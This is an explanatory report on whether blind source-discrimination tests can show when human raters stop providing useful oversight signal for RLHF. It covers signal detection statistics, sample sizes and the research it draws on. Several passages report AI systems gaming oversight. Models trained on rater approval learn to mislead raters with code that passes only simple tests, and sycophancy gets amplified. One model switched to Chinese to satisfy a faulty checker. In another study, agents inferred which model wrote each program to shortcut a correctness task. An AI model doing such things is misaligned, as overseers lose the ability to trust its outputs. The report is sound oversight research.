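# Using source-discrimination tests to detect when human raters stop adding oversight signal

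## What do human raters contribute, and when have they stopped contributing?

Developers of AI models rely on human raters, who may be crowd workers, ordinary users or paid experts, to judge what the models produce. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train the next version of a model or to check the current one. This works only while raters can see the differences that matter, which gets harder as models write longer and more technical answers. At some point, a developer may be paying for judgements that provide no useful information. One possible way to notice this is a source-discrimination test, in which the developer hides the labels on outputs from two known sources and checks whether raters can tell the sources apart.

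### From a choice to a training signal

The best-known method for training on human choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could handle complex behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to capture in a hand-written scoring rule.

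Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt and raters rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. It outputs one number per answer.
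3. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name "policy", answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm nudges the policy towards higher scores.

The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In this step, the reward model replaces the raters and reproduces their judgments, including anything they missed. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a policy optimized only for the score will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

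The link between choices and scores is a short formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and then looked for the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 0 means an even split.

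Some comparisons are easy to judge. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other breaks it in the opening line, "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". Anyone who can read can pick the right poem, even if they could not have written either.

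RLHF depends on raters recognising good behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues proposed it for tasks where people can do this without being able to demonstrate the behaviour themselves. Saturation occurs when people can no longer recognise good behaviour either. Training now uses much besides human preferences. Lambert describes recipes in which programs check answers to mathematical problems and AI models supply some of the preferences. The balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. The practical question for a developer is therefore where human raters' judgements still add something, more than whether to use human raters at all.

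### Oversight signal and three ways to lose it

Oversight signal is the information a judgement gives about which output is really better, in a form that a developer can use to train or check a model. Saturation is the point at which more judgements from a given pool of raters on a given task add no useful oversight signal. For example, crowd workers may be saturated on tax advice while accountants are not, and the same crowd workers may still judge poems very well.

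Raters can reach this point in at least three different ways.

The raters' judgements may be at chance, unrelated to which output is better. If raters split evenly on every pair, the formula above gives both answers the same score, and the policy has no difference in reward to optimise. Raters in this position may not feel that they are guessing. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on experts who rated AI answers about mental health. On one of the qualities they scored, the handling of boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, which means that roughly 9% of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. Each expert may have applied a coherent framework, but a label would still depend more on the rater than on the answer, and a reward model trained on such labels learns the raters' idiosyncrasies.

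Raters' judgements may also be sound but redundant, because an AI judge (a model that rates outputs in place of a person) already supplies the same information. But raters who are less accurate than the AI overall can still add information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

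In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three raters scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, which the paper calls the "opportunity", and the reverse was true on 15.5%, which it calls the "risk". The opportunity figure is weak evidence by itself, because someone tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions would also be right on half of the AI's mistakes. Better evidence is that raters contradict the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The published shares imply that these committees did, contradicting Sonnet on at least 37% of the items it had wrong and about 24% of those it had right. Some of that difference may come from pooling easy datasets with hard ones. Still, people's errors correlated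 less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60), so a second AI would have been a less useful check than the committee.

Ordinary users can also have this kind of information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model tried to repair flawed answers with and without a user's comments. An AI judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the answers that the model could repair only with the comments.

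In the worst case, human judgements track the wrong thing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and how it scores on an automatic reward that imitates the rater. The researchers trained small models on that reward, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which. On programming problems, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. As a result, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

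On reading questions with two possible answers, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% under one version of the reward. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the judgements still carried information, but they were negatively correlated with the correct answers. The raters had only three minutes per question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, and the models had 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures will not transfer to current systems, though the mechanism could. Collecting more judgements does not correct this kind of error. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which handles errors that fall evenly on both sides but not errors that consistently favour one side.

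### The test and the hypothesis

Source-discrimination tests compare either a weak model's outputs with a strong model's, or human work with AI work. In both cases, the experimenters know the source of each output and use it as the gold label, the answer they treat as correct when they score the raters.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is the standard cautionary example for comparing a weak model with a strong one. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT and showed crowd workers unlabelled outputs from both. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But most of the original gap between the small models and ChatGPT remained on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

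Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked untrained crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3.

This report examines the hypothesis that failing a source-discrimination test signals saturation, the point at which raters stop adding oversight signal. A failure could also mean that the outputs are equally good, or that the test was too weak to show what the raters could see. Source tests are still appealing because they cost little to run, their gold labels are beyond dispute, and scoring them doesn't require deciding which answer is better. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) report a case of a weak test in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*.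 Crowd workers who saw one story at a time gave human and GPT-2 stories similar average scores, but when the two appeared side by side, the human stories scored higher. English teachers could tell the two sources apart on the same material. Since the stories had not changed, it would have been a mistake to read the first result as a fact about them or about human raters in general.

The hypothesis also fits the three kinds of saturation unevenly. It applies best to judgements at chance. A source test includes no AI judge, so it cannot show whether the raters are redundant. Misled raters might well pass the test. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved the trained model's work noticeably more often, which in a blind comparison would look like successful discrimination between two models.

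### Who made it, which is better, and is it correct?

Much of the confusion about these tests comes from treating three different questions as one. Gudibande and colleagues print a pair of answers that shows the difference. ChatGPT and the imitation model were both asked how actor-critic methods, a family of machine-learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Both reply with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The two answers sound equally authoritative, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong from start to finish.

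A layperson has almost no way to tell which model wrote each answer, since the imitation model learned ChatGPT's style, and may reasonably rate the two answers as equally good. Only someone who knows the algorithms can say which answer is correct. Judgments of source, preference and correctness can also diverge in other ways. A rater might identify the source from a formatting habit that has no bearing on quality. And as Lambert points out, the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, so it may still be wrong if all of them are.

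Raters were asked different questions in the studies that supply evidence about source discrimination. Clark and colleagues asked about source, Gudibande and colleagues about preference, and Wen and colleagues about correctness. Karpinska and colleagues asked for scores on grammar, coherence, relevance and likability, then checked whether the scores separated the two sources.

Raters who can't identify a text's source may still be able to judge its quality. They can use quality to identify the source and beat chance if one source is better, they can see that it is better, and they know which source to expect the better work from. If they fail, at least one of these conditions is missing, and it may be the last. In the GPT-3 experiment, raters answered "human" about two thirds of the time, though half the texts came from the machine, and their explanations often cited grammar, spelling and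 style. Many of them expected machines to write badly, so they could notice a real difference between two texts and still draw the wrong conclusion about who wrote them. Asking raters which output is better, and scoring their choices against the known stronger model, removes this problem but introduces another, because the stronger model is better on average and can still produce the worse output on any particular item.

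### Where the diagnostic comes from

No one appears to have proposed source discrimination as a standard protocol for detecting rater saturation. The diagnostic combines parts from several research traditions, each with its own purposes.

Tests in which raters try to tell human text from AI text come from research on text generation. Clark and colleagues come closest to using such a test to diagnose problems with the raters, since they took their chance-level result as a reason to doubt evaluation by untrained raters as well as a sign of better models. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of that field, similarly argues that non-expert ratings have often led researchers to claim superhuman performance for systems whose faults experts could identify. Tests in which raters try to tell a weaker model's output from a stronger model's come from work on model comparison.

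The connection to training comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models more capable than their judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses weaker AI models as judges and treats their accuracy as a proxy for how useful their verdicts would be as a training signal. In sandwiching experiments, which are part of the same research, non-experts oversee a model that knows more than they do and experts check the result. The idea of redundancy comes from studies of complementarity, which occurs when human and AI judgements together do better than either alone.

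*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tries to find out why a score has stopped separating models, though its raters are AI judges. Role-play ratings had bunched together under vague criteria such as "logical coherence". When the researchers told the judges to count things instead, such as reasoning steps or contradictions in a character, the ratings separated the models again. Some ratings of emotional support stayed at the ceiling even though their criteria were already concrete, and the researchers concluded that the models really were alike in those cases. The equivalent for human raters would be to change the instructions, the time limit or the rater pool after a failed test, then repeat the test to see whether it fails again.

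## How is a source-discrimination test built and scored?

Food scientists have long used blind tests to find out whether tasters notice a change of ingredient, packaging or storage. The same methods can be used on AI outputs with few changes, comparing two models, or a person and a model, instead of two recipes. The biggest adjustment is accounting for what raters believe about AI writing. A taster looking for the sweeter of two drinks knows what sweetness is like, but a rater looking for the AI's answer may be wrong about how an AI writes.

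### Four formats

Experimenters can put the question to raters in four main ways:

| Format | What the rater sees | What the rater answers | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | One output | Did a person or an AI write this? | 50%, if each source supplies half the items |
| Two-item choice | One output from each source | Which one did the AI write? | 50% |
| Same-or-different | Two outputs | Do these come from the same source? | 50%, if half the pairs match |
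| Triangle test | Two outputs from one source and one from the other | Which is the odd one out? | 33% |

Labelling resembles the way people meet AI text outside an experiment, but the score depends partly on how readily a rater says "AI". The same-or-different question has a similar weakness. A rater calls two samples different only if the gap between them exceeds the rater's own standard, which Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) compare to a yardstick in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*. The yardstick's length varies between people and over time, and someone with a long one will answer "same" to pairs they can tell apart.

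In a two-item choice, the rater has to pick one output, so a general readiness to say "AI" has no effect. Raters can still favour whichever output comes first, so experimenters should show the pairs in both orders. Raters also need to know what they are looking for. The triangle test, in which they pick the odd one out of three samples, removes this requirement, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how the outputs differ. *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* lists the six possible orders as AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB. Tasters must answer even if they are guessing.

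The triangle test needs many more trials, however. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calculates that it needs 297 trials for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that raters would spot 74% of the time in a two-item choice. His approximate formula gives about 25 trials for the two-item choice. In a triangle test, the rater has to compare three distances, and two samples of the same product can easily seem further apart than either does from the third.

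This problem is worse with text. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* says that samples in a triangle test should differ only in the modification being studied. Two cups from one batch of soup nearly meet that condition, but two answers from one model may differ in length, structure and even conclusion, so the answer that looks like the odd one out may not be the one from the other source. The two-item choice is therefore the better default for most AI outputs.

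### Sensitivity, bias and d′

Raters who label single items can score poorly either because they can't tell the sources apart or because they can but lean too heavily towards one answer. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Engineers used it in developing radar, and psychologists later applied it to human perception.

The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how "AI-like" it is. These impressions vary, so those from the two sources form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell the sources apart. Response bias depends on the cutoff above which the rater answers "AI".

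To calculate both, experimenters record the hit rate H (the share of AI outputs that the rater labels "AI") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of human outputs that the rater labels "AI"). Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion c is 0 for a rater who favors neither answer and negative for one who says "AI" too readily.

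A rater with a d′ of 1 and no lean toward either label calls 69% of AI outputs and 31% of human outputs "AI", so they are right 69% of the time. If the rater becomes more suspicious and lowers the cutoff by one standard deviation, the hit rate rises to 93% and the false-alarm rate to 69%. Accuracy falls to 62%, even though the rater can tell the two sources apart as well as before.

Bias can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the training session contained 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, a mix that might have taught analysts to answer "AI" more often. But d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion shifted by only 0.12, a change that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore appears to reflect better discrimination.

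Scoring a two-item choice is simpler. The rater compares two impressions and picks the output that seems more AI-like. On average the impressions differ by d′, but both are noisy, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. The probability p of a correct choice is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Rearranged, this gives

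d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(p)

- If raters are right 76% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.76) is about 0.71, and multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about 1.0.
- If they are right 56% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.56) is about 0.15, and d′ is about 0.21.

Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest treating a d′ of 1 as a threshold because it corresponds to 76% correct, about halfway between guessing and perfect discrimination. A d′ of 2 corresponds to 92% correct.

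These conversions matter because the same sensitivity produces different percentages in different formats. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants labelled 18 videos as AI-generated or human-made and were right 62% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias toward either label. The formula predicts that they would get about 68% right if they saw the videos in pairs. The difference is larger for the triangle test. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, close to half the panel picked out the odd egg when some of the hens had eaten oats and corn. The d′ was 1.41, equivalent to about 84% correct in a two-item choice.

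### Scores below chance

A rater who sees no difference between two sources will be right about half the time. A rater who scores well below half over many trials must be noticing a real difference but attaching it to the wrong source. The formula then gives a negative d′. A score of 44% gives a d′ of −0.21, which is as far from zero as the d′ for a score of 56%. Once reversed, the choices carry just as much information about the source.

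The clearest example has an AI model as the rater. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written answers to questions about characters' thoughts and motives in short stories, then paired each AI answer with a human one. They kept only correct answers, so that mistakes would not give away the source. Some raters had to find the AI's answer and others had to find the human's. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than people's. When GPT-4 itself was the rater and had to find the AI's answer, it treated length as a sign of AI and scored above chance, with a d′ of 0.79. When it had to find the human's answer, it treated length as a sign of a human and its d′ was −1.11. (These figures leave out the √2 adjustment, so they are about 1.4 times as large as the formula above would give.)

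Averaging the two conditions gives a d′ of −0.16, which would suggest the rater barely noticed any difference. A test with only one wording could also mislead, because human raters judging GPT-5's answers had a d′ of 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. Both wordings are worth using and analysing separately.

To investigate scores near 50%, Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a failure of encoding, where the texts contain no usable information about their source, from a failure of readout, where the information is present but the rater doesn't extract it. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for GPT-5's, so the texts did contain usable information. That information may not have been related to quality, since the answers were all correct.

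People can also misread the cues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers identified the source of poems with 46.6% accuracy and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Like many raters in Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, these readers may have expected machines to write badly and so assumed that people wrote the poems they preferred.

Standard sensory statistics can hide below-chance scores. Christensen's software reports a d′ of 0 for any score at or below chance, and its difference test checks only for scores above chance. This is reasonable when tasters can recognize the attribute being tested, such as sweetness. A source-discrimination test needs a two-sided significance test, which checks for scores both above and below 50%.

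### How many judgements does a test need?

Small differences take many judgements to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for how many are needed when raters choose between two models' answers. The preference margin δ is the distance between 50% and the share of raters choosing one answer. The same calculation works for a two-item source test, with δ as the distance between raters' accuracy and 50%.

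The rule follows from how much a percentage varies by luck. With n independent judgements, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, it has to land at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. If the true share were exactly that far away, the test would succeed only half the time. For a 90% chance of success (90% power), the true share has to be a further 1.28 standard deviations out. So

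δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

In Lee's worked example, one model wins 56% of comparisons. That is a margin of 0.06 over an even split, so the test needs about 2.63/0.06², or 731, judgements. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number needed. A 60% share takes about 263 judgements and a 52% share about 6,600. These are best-case figures because they leave out ties and assume independent judgements.

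Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but a pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate. If 28 of 50 judgements favour one model, the observed share is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide first what margin would matter in practice, then plan a test large enough to detect it.

This arithmetic also explains why a non-significant result is not evidence that two sources are equal. If raters' true accuracy at identifying the source is 56% and a team collects 100 judgements, the result will be significant only about one time in five. The other four times, raters will appear unable to tell the sources apart only because the test is too small.

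In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues placed undisclosed AI agents in online discussion groups and asked 786 participants to label their teammates as "human", "AI" or "not sure". Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the humans as AI. This gave a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257), and the researchers concluded that people did not distinguish AI from human teammates above chance.

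That wording is accurate for the participants' labels, but their ratings did separate the sources. They gave the AI agents lower average ratings for humanness (5.10 against 5.40) and trust, and both differences were statistically significant. The label results are also compatible with some ability to tell the sources apart, because the top of the interval corresponds to about 57% correct in a two-item choice.

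Some sensory researchers are careful not to treat a failure to distinguish samples as proof that they are similar. In *Relative Effects of Sensory Modalities and Importance of Fatty Acid Sensitivity*, tasters did not reliably distinguish a sample with 2.5% fat from samples with 5% and 10%. The researchers did not call the samples similar, because the power of the two comparisons was only 35% and 46%.

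### Showing that accuracy is close to chance

An equivalence test can show that raters' accuracy lies within some limit of 50%, though no experiment can show that it is exactly 50%. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

The usual equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that accuracy lies outside limits the team has set, such as 45% and 55%. The team then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject accuracy of 45% or lower and one to reject accuracy of 55% or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that accuracy lies between the limits. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside them.

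Lakens recommends looking at this result alongside the ordinary significance test, which depends on whether the 95% interval includes chance. Together they allow four outcomes. With invented numbers and limits of 45% and 55%, they look like this:

| Judgements | Correct | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 51% | 48.9–53.1% | 48.6–53.4% | Close to chance |
| 400 | 58% | 53.9–62.1% | 53.2–62.8% | Raters discriminate |
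| 2,500 | 52.5% | 50.9–54.1% | 50.5–54.5% | Raters discriminate, but by less than the limit |
| 100 | 52% | 43.8–60.2% | 42.2–61.8% | Undetermined |

The first and last rows would both count as failures in an ordinary test, but only the first row supports the claim that raters can barely tell the sources apart.

Sensory scientists use a related one-sided test, the similarity test, which checks only whether accuracy is below an upper limit. Christensen works through a case with 100 trials, a 50% chance level and a limit of two thirds correct. A team can claim similarity if tasters get 58 or fewer right. This will happen about 96% of the time if the tasters are guessing, but only 38% of the time if their true accuracy is 60%, which is still under the limit.

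For a source test, the team should use both a lower and an upper limit. With only an upper limit, raters who got 30% right would pass as unable to tell the sources apart, even though they had noticed a large difference and misread it.

Showing that accuracy is within 5 points of chance takes about 1,080 independent judgements, at 5% significance and 90% power. The calculation resembles Lee's. Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires the result to stay 1.645 standard deviations inside its limit. Even if raters are guessing, luck can push the result too far in either direction, so the 10% risk of an inconclusive test splits into 5% on each side, which adds another 1.645. With L as the limit,

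n = 0.25 × ((1.645 + 1.645)/L)²

For L = 0.05, this comes to 1,082 judgements. zarathucorp's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, uses the same formula. The calculation assumes true accuracy is exactly 50%. If it is 52%, the chance of demonstrating equivalence with 1,082 judgements drops from 90% to about 63%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of limit, so the team should set it before seeing any data, based on how much discrimination would still be useful to the developer. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a limit can use the smallest effect their budget lets them detect, but this is poor advice for a team testing for saturation. With 100 judgements, the formula gives a limit of about 16 points, so "equivalent to chance" would include raters who were right 65% of the time.

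### When one rater gives many judgements

These sample sizes all assume independent judgements. Real tests usually ask each rater for many judgements, and a rater who does well on one item is likely to do well on others. Additional judgements from the same rater therefore add less information than the same number from new raters.

The standard correction multiplies the required sample by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

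1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements from each rater. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much more alike one rater's results are than results from different raters. At ρ = 0, each judgement counts in full. At ρ = 1, every rater is either always right or always wrong, so a second judgement from the same person adds nothing. According to the article, most values in practice fall between 0 and 0.20.

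Suppose a team needs 1,082 independent judgements and plans to collect 20 from each rater, with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the team needs about 2,110 judgements from 106 raters.

Collecting more judgements from a small group of raters soon adds little information. Ten raters giving 100 judgements each produce 1,000 judgements, but at ρ = 0.05 these are equivalent to only about 168 independent ones. However many judgements the ten raters give, the total can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent ones, which is the number of raters divided by ρ. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 3,824 people and taking one judgement from each.

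Judgements can also cluster by item. If many raters see the same unusually clumsy human essay, their answers will tend to agree. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports 1,999 judgements of paired documents, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. Judges picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54.13% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.0002 was calculated as if every response were independent. A design effect of about 3.6 would make the result non-significant, and if 50 judges had seen each pair, a ρ of just over 0.05 would produce a design effect that large.

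Variation between raters can matter more than the average. If half the raters identify the source 70% of the time and the other half, who have the cues backwards, do so 30% of the time, average accuracy is 50%. A large enough equivalence test would place that close to chance, even though every rater sees a difference. Here ρ would be 0.16, compared with 0 if all the raters were guessing. A team should therefore look at individual scores as well as the average, which takes a fair number of judgements per person. Yan and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and concluded that discrimination was uniformly poor, but participants made only two judgements each on average, too few to identify a skilled minority.

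## What does a failed test say about the training signal?

Raters who score close to chance on a well-designed source test may still provide a useful training signal. That depends on how much each judgement reveals about which output is better, and on whether the raters' mistakes cancel out when the developer pools many judgements.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose one of two outputs is better and the developer has no idea which. Information theory puts this uncertainty at one bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. A rater who picks the better output with probability p = ½ + δ reduces the uncertainty to

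H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

so the judgement is worth 1 − H(p) bits. When δ is small, this is close to

(2 / ln 2) × δ² ≈ 2.89δ² bits

Lee proves a matching result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each judgement carries at least 2δ² nats if δ is at most ¼.

A rater who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits per comparison, and one who is right 55% of the time provides 0.007 bits. Even in the best case, matching one judgement from the first rater takes about 26 from the second.

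The formula squares δ, so it gives the same value whether raters lean towards the right answer or the wrong one. In the reading experiment described earlier, misled raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Each of their judgements carried about 0.02 bits, but a developer could use that information only by knowing to reverse the labels.

### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

A single judgement with a 55% chance of being right provides very little information, but a developer can collect many. If 101 raters with that accuracy judge the same pair independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 raters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

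Developers seldom pay for 101 opinions on one pair, but a reward model gets a similar benefit from pooling judgements across thousands of different pairs. One rater may be swayed by a joke and another may misread a date, but these errors have no consistent direction, while accurate responses are still preferred slightly more often. Reward models can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that one remained competitive after a quarter of its labels were corrupted. Raters who are right 55% of the time have therefore not reached saturation, though their judgements may cost more than they are worth.

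All of this depends on the raters making different mistakes. Another pool might also be right 55% of the time on average, but with accuracy that varies between pairs. On 62.5% of the pairs, 70% of raters choose correctly. On the other 37.5%, the worse output has a misleading appeal, such as a confident tone, and only 30% of raters choose correctly. A majority vote of 101 raters now picks the better output on about 62.5% of pairs. A million raters would do no better, because most of them would still be wrong on the misleading pairs, and the extra votes would only make those wrong answers look more certain.

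Both pools have the same average score, so a developer can't use it to determine which one they have, but they can use the results for individual pairs if they have gold labels for those pairs.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, shows how a shared mistake can enter the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Some raters will resist this bias, but few will be equally biased towards answers that contradict the user, so the errors don't cancel out.

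### Why training finds the shared mistakes

A small shared lean can have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised process with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, in which the only brake is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write β for the strength of that penalty. If a confident version of an answer has a higher reward score than a careful version, training changes the odds of the model writing the confident one:

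new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose raters choose the confident version 55% of the time, even though it is less accurate. Under the formula that links choices to scores, this gives a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds that the model writes the confident version rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that wrote it 10% of the time before training would write it 45% of the time afterward. With β at 0.05, it would do so 86% of the time.

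When raters split evenly between two kinds of answer, there is no gap in reward score, so training doesn't change the odds of producing either one. Training therefore reinforces whatever raters consistently favour. If 55% of their choices go to the better answer, training can turn that faint preference for accuracy into a strong habit. Even unlimited data doesn't help when raters lean towards the worse answer, because the reward model has learned their preferences correctly.

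*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a consistent difference between paired answers can greatly change what a model writes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 such sections per answer to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three sections, the average rose only to 6.1. The experiment used no human raters, but raters who slightly preferred headings would give a developer data with the same kind of bias.

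*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that carry out alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. The paper's main concern is tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A lack of criteria isn't enough to cause trouble, since people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even though few could write down exactly how they do it.

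The argument is that, on tasks people judge badly, training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Since reviewers share many of the same biases, a second reviewer is likely to miss them too. The same problem affects bodies of evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe may all depend on one mistaken assumption, and someone who treats them as independent will then be far too confident.

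This is an argument about what training is likely to do, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch. The argument fits the programming experiment in which approval rose and correctness barely changed. It also suggests that a source test could start to fail even if the gap in correctness is as wide as before, because as a model loses the faults that raters can see, its wrong answers will look more like a better model's right ones.

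Some shared mistakes do less harm because the model never learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on training with automatic checkers instead of human raters. In one case, faulty tests for programming problems passed some programs they should have rejected. This inflated the training reward, but the share of undeserved passes didn't grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems stayed the same. In another case, though, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

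The same paper reports that training with judges of 81% accuracy or lower made a model worse, while training with judges of 92% accuracy or higher improved it. Those thresholds come from particular experiments and don't set a minimum for human raters, but they show that training can fail to help even when judges are right much more often than chance.

### Source and quality are separate abilities

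Raters' ability to identify the source and their ability to identify the better output can occur in any combination:

| | Raters can identify the better output | Raters cannot identify the better output |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters can identify the source** | Specialists read the two answers about actor-critic methods, see that one is wrong throughout and infer that the weaker model wrote it. Not saturated. | Raters recognise a model by the way it lays out a proof but cannot follow the mathematics. Saturated, despite passing the test. |
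| **Raters cannot identify the source** | Readers choose the goldfish poem that keeps to the letter g, with no idea which model wrote it. Not saturated, despite failing the test. | Laypeople find the two actor-critic answers equally authoritative. Saturated. |

Only the right-hand column shows the kind of saturation in which raters' judgements carry no information about quality. Raters in the left-hand column could still be redundant if an AI judge already makes the same choices. When raters can identify neither the source nor the better output, the outputs may be equally good. The actor-critic answers do differ in quality, since a specialist can see the difference, so the developer needs different raters for them.

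Raters who recognise the source can also appear to judge quality when they are not. AI agents did this in an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, when they had to predict which computer programs were correct. The researchers had collected programs from several models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers. But the agents worked out which programs came from the same model, and then which models' programs were more often correct. A human rater who favours tidier answers because they are usually right is using a similar shortcut.

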